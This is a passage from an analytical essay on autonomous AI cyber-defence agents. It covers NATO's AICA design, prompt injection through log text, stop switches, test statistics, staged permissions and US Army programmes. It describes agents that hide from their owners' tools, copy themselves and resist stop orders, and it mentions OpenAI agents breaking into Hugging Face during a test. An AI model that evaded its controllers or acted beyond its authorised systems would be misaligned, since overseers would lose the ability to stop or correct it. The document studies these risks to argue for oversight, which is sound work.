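Timing can be random too. In the architecture report's appendix on game theory, Martin Drašar describes FlipIt, a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one machine, and neither can tell who has it without making a move. The defender regains control by restarting the machine from a trusted state. If the defender does this every midnight, the attacker can return at one minute past. Unpredictable restarts would help against an intruder who has seized the agent itself, though each restart would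 briefly interrupt protection. Drašar cautions that game theory may be hard to apply here, because defenders don't know what the attacker wants.

For language-model agents, Shah recommends granting as few privileges as possible, having a person confirm every change, and using a separate program to check commands before they run. A person can't confirm changes quickly enough during a fast attack, but the other two measures suit a cyber-defence agent, particularly if it can use only prepared commands. An intruder could still trick such an agent into isolating the wrong machine, but not into deleting a database.

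The agent should also treat log text as data, not as instructions. Pandey and Bhujang recommend recording where each piece of text came from and making the model cite specific fields whenever it concludes that an event is harmless. A stricter design would keep raw text away from the model. An ordinary program could read the log and pass on only facts in a fixed format, such as "14 failed logins in one minute". The model would lose details that an analyst might find useful, but an attacker would have almost nowhere to write instructions. Trained policies like those in CAGE-2, which receive only 52 bits, already have this protection, though forged alerts can still fool them.

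### Hiding from malware but not from its owners

The NATO group also wanted the agent to protect itself. Its architecture requires AICA to reside on its platform "in a persistent and stealthy manner" and to resist compromise. Kott and colleagues want camouflage and communication channels that are as covert as possible, because malware that knows about the agent will try to find and destroy it. In exceptional cases of military necessity, the agent may also copy itself to another friendly computer. In the workshop report, Nathaniel Evans wants agents to be able to clone themselves to be more resilient.

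Under the same architecture, a controller must be able to observe, direct and modify the agent's actions when communications permit. The agent must also report, on request, data that help the controller judge whether the agent is trustworthy. Kott adds that the agent should not deceive its operators.

The agent must hide from malware and report to its owners, but in practice these requirements can conflict. Malware with an administrator's powers can see whatever the owner's tools on that computer can see, so an agent that hides from the malware probably has to hide from those tools too. The agent's reports may also reveal its presence, but if it stays silent, its controllers can't tell whether it is hiding, destroyed or under enemy control.

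An intruder with a stolen administrator's password may order the agent to stop. If the agent obeys, the platform loses its defender, but if it resists everyone with that password, its owners may be unable to stop it when it malfunctions. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent protect its files and processes from other software, but put its stop control on separate hardware that it can't influence. On a vehicle, this could be a physical switch for the crew that malware can't operate. A drone would need a remote stop control with its own secret key, and the enemy would try to steal the key or jam the signal.

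The group's roadmap leaves stealth and trustworthiness to its third and last phase, after the agent has learned to plan and to adapt to new malware. That seems late for trustworthiness. Stealth is much easier to justify on a military platform under attack than in an office, where administrators need to know what is running on their computers.

### The dispute over "good viruses"

Kott and colleagues knew that a hidden, self-copying program would remind readers of the "good virus", an idea that security specialists had rejected years earlier. WeLiveSecurity's *the good virus white knight or red queen* (2011) describes how the researcher Fred Cohen thought viruses might have useful applications. Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, set out the problems with several proposals and listed conditions that any beneficial virus would have to meet. Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent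 Worms*, objected that it is wrong to patch other people's machines without their consent. Igor Muttik's talk, summarised in DEF CON's *Good Viruses. Evaluating the Risks* (2008), focused on how hard it is to control self-copying code. One of his examples was a virus that somebody had accidentally created in a self-modifying tool.

The NATO group answers that AICA copies itself only under explicit conditions and between authorised military computers. This addresses Schneier's objection, because the owner has consented. It addresses Muttik's less well, because the limits on copying are themselves software, which may contain errors and which an intruder might alter. The group also considers letting the agent change its own policies and goals during a mission, which makes an accident in a self-modifying tool a worrying precedent.

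The group also argued that the concerns were irrelevant because AICA is for military use. *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (Cobb and Lee, 2014), written for a conference of NATO's own cyber-defence centre, had already argued that states should check their plans for such code against the old objections. Kott's 2023 chapter, which also covers civilian machines, drops the military-use argument but still relies on the limits on copying.

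Owners could get much of the benefit of self-copying, without letting the agent copy itself, by installing a dormant copy on each computer in advance, as AICA's master-client layout already allows. A copy would start when it received a signed order or when it had received no messages from the active agent for a long time. Dormant copies take up storage and share any flaw in the original, and an intruder who jams the network might start them all at once. But the owners would know where every copy is if they had to withdraw the agent.

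## What testing and permission should come before it acts alone?

An owner who has capped the agent's actions, put its stop control on separate hardware and made its evidence harder to forge may still not know whether to leave it unsupervised. Tests can answer part of that question. To answer the rest, the owner has to watch the agent work with limited powers, and an authorised person must approve each further power.

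### One agent, a group, then a realistic network

Blowers, Harney and Wehner, writing in the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, asked for tests of one agent by itself, then of a group of agents that communicate, and finally of that group in a realistic copy of the environment where it would work. They thought the methods of the time could test a single device in isolation, and called for research on the other two kinds of test.

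The three gateways in the earlier example show why testing at one level isn't enough. Even a test of all three together might count the blocked traffic as a success, unless the scenario included a base under fire. Blowers, Harney and Wehner therefore want definitions of success and failure that hold across several environments. These are harder to write than a list of things the agent must never do.

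Published experiments cover parts of this programme. The Swedish test put one agent in a realistic network, and CAGE-4 puts five in a simulated one. The workshop's third level would put several agents in a realistic network.

Research agencies in the UK, the US and Canada are working together towards such agents. According to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, DARPA and Canada's Department of National Defence formalised a collaboration on AI and cybersecurity in 2024. It builds on defence-funded research whose stated goal is fully autonomous cyber defence. Researchers in this field use simulators of increasing realism, named after stages of British schooling. Yawning Titan, the abstract simulator used in the reward experiments, is "reception-level". PrimAITE is "primary-level" and adds ordinary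 users and more realistic attackers. If a policy succeeds in the first but fails in the second, the failure does no damage to a real network, but success in both is still weak evidence of how the policy would perform on real machines.

Guarino, Komárková and Rowell would test AGENTX against real attackers as well as simulated ones. They suggest using elaborate decoys in place of real servers, so that an attacker who breaks in can't misuse them. They would also run the test long enough for the agent to learn from each attack.

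### What a proof can cover

Thomas and Drašar hope that designers will eventually understand machine learning well enough to prove how an agent can behave. They also describe a weaker alternative, a set of tests exhaustive enough to give "informal guarantees".

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every possible input, including inputs nobody thought to test. Proofs work best for small programs with exact rules, such as the separate program that checks the agent's requests. Engineers could plausibly prove that this checker never forwards a request to isolate a protected machine, or never allows more than five isolations in any 60 minutes.

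Proving how the agent's own policy will behave is harder. A CAGE-2 policy receives 52 bits, so it has 2⁵² possible inputs, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 143 years. Proof tools can sometimes avoid this by checking whole ranges of inputs at once. They might prove, for instance, that a small neural network never restores a server when no machine has raised an alert. Nobody has a practical way to prove such things about a large language model that writes its own commands.

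No proof can establish that the agent isolates only compromised machines, because that depends on facts the agent can't observe. A proof also relies on assumptions that may be wrong. For example, the list of protected machines might be incomplete, or the number of inputs might be miscounted, as happened before CrowdStrike's crash.

### Counting clean runs

Where proof isn't possible, testers can let the agent make many decisions and count the unjustified destructive actions. Suppose they see none in *n* independent decisions. If each decision had a probability *p* of being such an action, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

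(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The testers can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. An agent with a higher rate would have spoiled its record in at least 95 of 100 such tests.

An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day makes 365,000 a year. Supporting a claim of fewer than one unjustified destructive action a year takes 3 × 365,000, or about 1.1 million, decisions with no such action. The last column below assumes one decision every 30 seconds, the pace of the Swedish test.

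| Claim to support | Clean decisions needed | Time on one cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one a day | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| Fewer than one a month | 91,000 | 32 days |
| Fewer than one a year | 1.1 million | 380 days |
| Fewer than one in ten years | 11 million | More than 10 years |

Testing in a simulator is far quicker. At the MAL Simulator's training speed, 1.1 million decisions would take roughly an hour. But the result would apply only to the simulated network. If the simulated staff never run a nightly backup, the agent could have a perfect record and still stop the first real backup it encounters.

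The required count also grows with the fleet. If 500 vehicles carry the agent and the owner wants fewer than one such action a year across all of them, the count rises to about 550 million.

A single failure during testing raises the number of decisions needed to support the one-a-year claim from 1.1 million to about 1.7 million. If engineers respond by retraining the agent, the count strictly speaking starts again from zero, because the retrained agent is a new one. They may also be tempted to test many versions and keep whichever has a clean record. If 20 versions each fail once a year on average, one would be expected to pass the 1.1-million-decision test by luck.

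Even with no attacker involved, the weakest assumption is that test decisions are independent of each other. Suppose an agent misjudges one network in ten because of how the network's servers are arranged. A million decisions without error on one network show that the agent probably doesn't misjudge that network. They are almost no evidence about the next network, because they all test the same server arrangement and so count as only one trial.

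### Why an intruder spoils the count

Suppose a rare combination of alerts makes the agent shut down a healthy server, and ordinary work produces that combination once in ten million decisions. The agent has about a 90 per cent chance of passing the 1.1-million-decision test. A pass would be the right result, since at 1,000 decisions a day the accident would happen about once in 27 years.

An intruder who discovers the combination can reproduce it at will. The trials are then no longer independent, because the intruder repeats what worked and drops what didn't. There is also no fixed *p* to estimate, since the failure rate depends on what the intruder chooses to do. Testing another ten million decisions on ordinary traffic wouldn't help much, because it would measure only how often failures happen by accident.

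Counting attackers makes more sense. If 20 skilled teams each spend a week trying to turn the agent against its own network and all of them fail, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 14 per cent of teams with comparable skill, time and knowledge would succeed. This is a much weaker claim than the one about accidents. Each team should get a copy of the agent to practise on, because an enemy might get one by capturing a vehicle, and the result wouldn't cover attackers who know more than the teams did. Automated attackers like Trident could make far more attempts, but a thousand runs of the same attacker are likely to miss the same weaknesses.

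*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argues that one person can deploy an automated attack with little infrastructure, while automated defence needs extensive integration, validation and coordination. It also describes a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to control them. The paper is a structured expert judgement, developed in weekly meetings over three months, and doesn't measure the gap. But the difference between attack and defence seems real, and it means that defenders will always feel pressure to cut testing short.

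### Permission in stages

No affordable test will justify giving the agent all its powers on the first day, so owners can grant them a few at a time:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What its owner can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Propose a response, which people may carry out | How often it proposes something harmful during ordinary work |
| Act with approval | Carry out a response once a person agrees | Whether its commands do what it predicted |
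| Act alone on reversible steps | Block a connection briefly, isolate a laptop for 15 minutes, place a decoy | How much disruption its mistakes cause, and whether rollback works |
| Act alone on more | Restore machines, isolate servers, perhaps eventually delete files | How it handles a whole attack |

The first stage produces evidence quickly. The better agent in the Swedish test acted about seven times an hour. At that rate, an agent would propose 300 actions in less than two days. If analysts found none of them harmful, the rate of harmful proposals would probably be below 1 per cent, which might be low enough for briefly isolating office laptops. For deleting files, an owner might want a rate below one in 100,000. Showing that would take 300,000 harmless proposals, or nearly five years. Counting harmless proposals can therefore justify the third stage, but will rarely justify letting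 an agent delete files. The safety of deletion will have to depend mainly on backups and external limits.

The owner should grant permission for a type of action on a type of machine, not for the agent as a whole, because an excellent record on laptops does not show how the agent will perform on servers. The permission should lapse when someone retrains the agent, replaces its language model or substantially changes the network.

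Thomas and Drašar expect officials to sort agents into standard classes, so that nobody has to evaluate every agent afresh in every setting. A military system could then accept only certain classes. The Swedish results are a reason to be cautious about skipping those evaluations, because the same agent did much worse once simulated employees were present.

### The US Army in 2026

The US Army has described these stages at conferences. The US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an event at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 with 14 executives from technology companies. In the scenario, set in 2027, an enemy's AI launched repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command,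 wanted a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents after the exercise. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since commanders might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

The earlier calculation supports him, because in war an alert is more likely to be real and delay does more harm. But a wartime setting would give the agent the most freedom when conditions are least familiar to it and a capable enemy is trying to fool it. The Army would need to test that setting thoroughly in peacetime.

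**Task Force Lexington**, set up in April, builds agents for Army Cyber Command. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that it has about eight to ten members and trains agents for particular jobs, such as host analyst or data engineer. By August, 17 teams of agents were searching the Defense Department's network every day. Eubank and his staff met daily to decide on the agents' limits and on which risks a person should answer for, and at the time they decided that a person should answer for all of them.

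The US Army's agents qualify for work much as soldiers do. They began in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to The Vanguard USA, and were gradually let into the Army's part of the live network. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* adds that each agent needs a job qualification before it gets a supervised mission. Ceder explains in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) that a governance board then decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. Eubank said that, as of 12 October, a person was in the loop for all the agents' work and none had strayed.

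This approach is cautious, but the analogy with soldiers has limits. A person who passes an exam can usually handle a slightly different question, whereas software may fail on it in ways no examiner would expect. The task force also retrains an agent that makes a mistake, which is sensible but reduces the value of its earlier record.

"In the loop" may also mean less human oversight than it suggests. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that each machine team checks in with its human team daily. A daily review can correct an agent's recurring errors, but it comes too late to stop the agent from wrongly isolating a system. He also says that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If so, reviewers can't check all of that work in a day and will have to rely on samples. The Army hasn't published error rates that would let outsiders judge how well this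 works.

**Project Griffin** is the Army's attempt to buy agents that respond to attacks as well as detect them. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the August request to industry. The Army wants a central decision-making system that acts through existing security products, such as Microsoft Defender. The request covers seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching. It also requires:

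- a complete, automatic audit trail of every action
- confidence thresholds that administrators can set, adjust and audit
- a "master kill switch" that stops pending higher-tier actions within seconds
- an "undo" function that reverses the agents' commands.

The agent's undo command, kill switch and confidence threshold each need a separate test before it acts alone. An undo command works only if it can still reach the affected machine. A kill switch for pending actions does not reverse completed ones. A confidence threshold is reliable only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the agent reports 90 per cent confidence that each of 200 alerts is a real attack, about 180 should be. If only 120 are, a threshold of 90 per cent lets through four times as many mistakes as the administrators expect.

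The Army narrowed 108 submissions to ten companies and chose two. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports that the Army announced the two, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, on 26 October. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) puts the pilot's total value at $2.6 million, which is small for a military programme. Pugh says the agents will respond either within limits set by a human operator or together with one.

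The Army hasn't settled which actions it will allow. Pugh says its existing monitoring system, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't include false alarms. The Army also plans to buy automated "purple teaming", in which simulated attackers test the defences, but The Vanguard USA reports that Pugh gave no date for that request. It would be better to have the simulated attackers ready before the agents act alone.

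### Who may authorise what

An agent can't take responsibility for a decision, so every power it has must come from a person entitled to grant it. In a military unit, commanders delegate these powers through the rules of engagement. A sensible division for a defensive agent might look like this:

| Action | Who should permit it in advance |
|---|---|
| Scan the owner's machines or place decoys on them | The network's administrator |
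| Isolate an office laptop briefly | The administrator, under a standing rule |
| Take a ship's navigation computer offline | The ship's commander |
| Change anything on an ally's or contractor's machine | That ally or contractor, by prior agreement |
| Disrupt the intruder's own server | A government authority with the legal power to order it |

The best-known US policy on military autonomy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The January 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. A purely defensive software agent is therefore exempt from the directive's special reviews, but it is still subject to the law and to a commander's orders. An agent built into an armed vehicle is a harder case, because the vehicle's weapons may still fall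 under the directive. The Pentagon adopted a new AI strategy in January 2026, so a programme office should check the text in force before relying on the exemption.

NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, have no such exemption for cyber systems. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability includes testing for well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Griffin's audit trail and kill switch would serve these principles. But the principles don't specify how many clean trials are enough or who may let an agent isolate a server, so each country must decide.

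The clearest legal distinction is between acting on the owner's network and acting on anyone else's. An owner can generally authorise software to block traffic or shut down machines on its own network, subject to contracts and privacy law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act broadly prohibit unauthorised access to other people's computers, and neither gives victims a general right to hack back. The server used in an attack may also belong to an innocent company that the attacker has broken into.

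Armed forces can act on other people's networks under separate authority. The 2018 edition of US joint doctrine for cyberspace operations distinguishes internal defensive measures, which stay within the defended network, from response actions, which take place on outside networks without their owners' permission. Response actions need a properly coordinated military order. States disagree about when such an operation violates another country's sovereignty, so an agent should not make that judgement.

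The US Army is also seeking agents to attack enemy networks. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned tool that would copy itself through an adversary's network, disable targets and then erase itself. According to the project's web page, it must "operate with minimal human oversight". It is not known whether a working version exists. ECHOTRIBBLE would need quite different permission from a Griffin agent, even if the two shared much of their software.

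In allied operations, even a purely defensive agent may need another country's consent to act. If Blue-23's device had belonged to another NATO country, Blue-17 would have needed that country's consent in advance to replace the agent there, because there would be no time to ask during the attack.

The agent may also act on outside systems without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. An Army official called that incident a "reality check". A separate program should therefore refuse any action on an address outside an approved list. Someone has to keep the list current, because cloud providers reassign addresses, and an address the Army was using may belong to someone else within hours.
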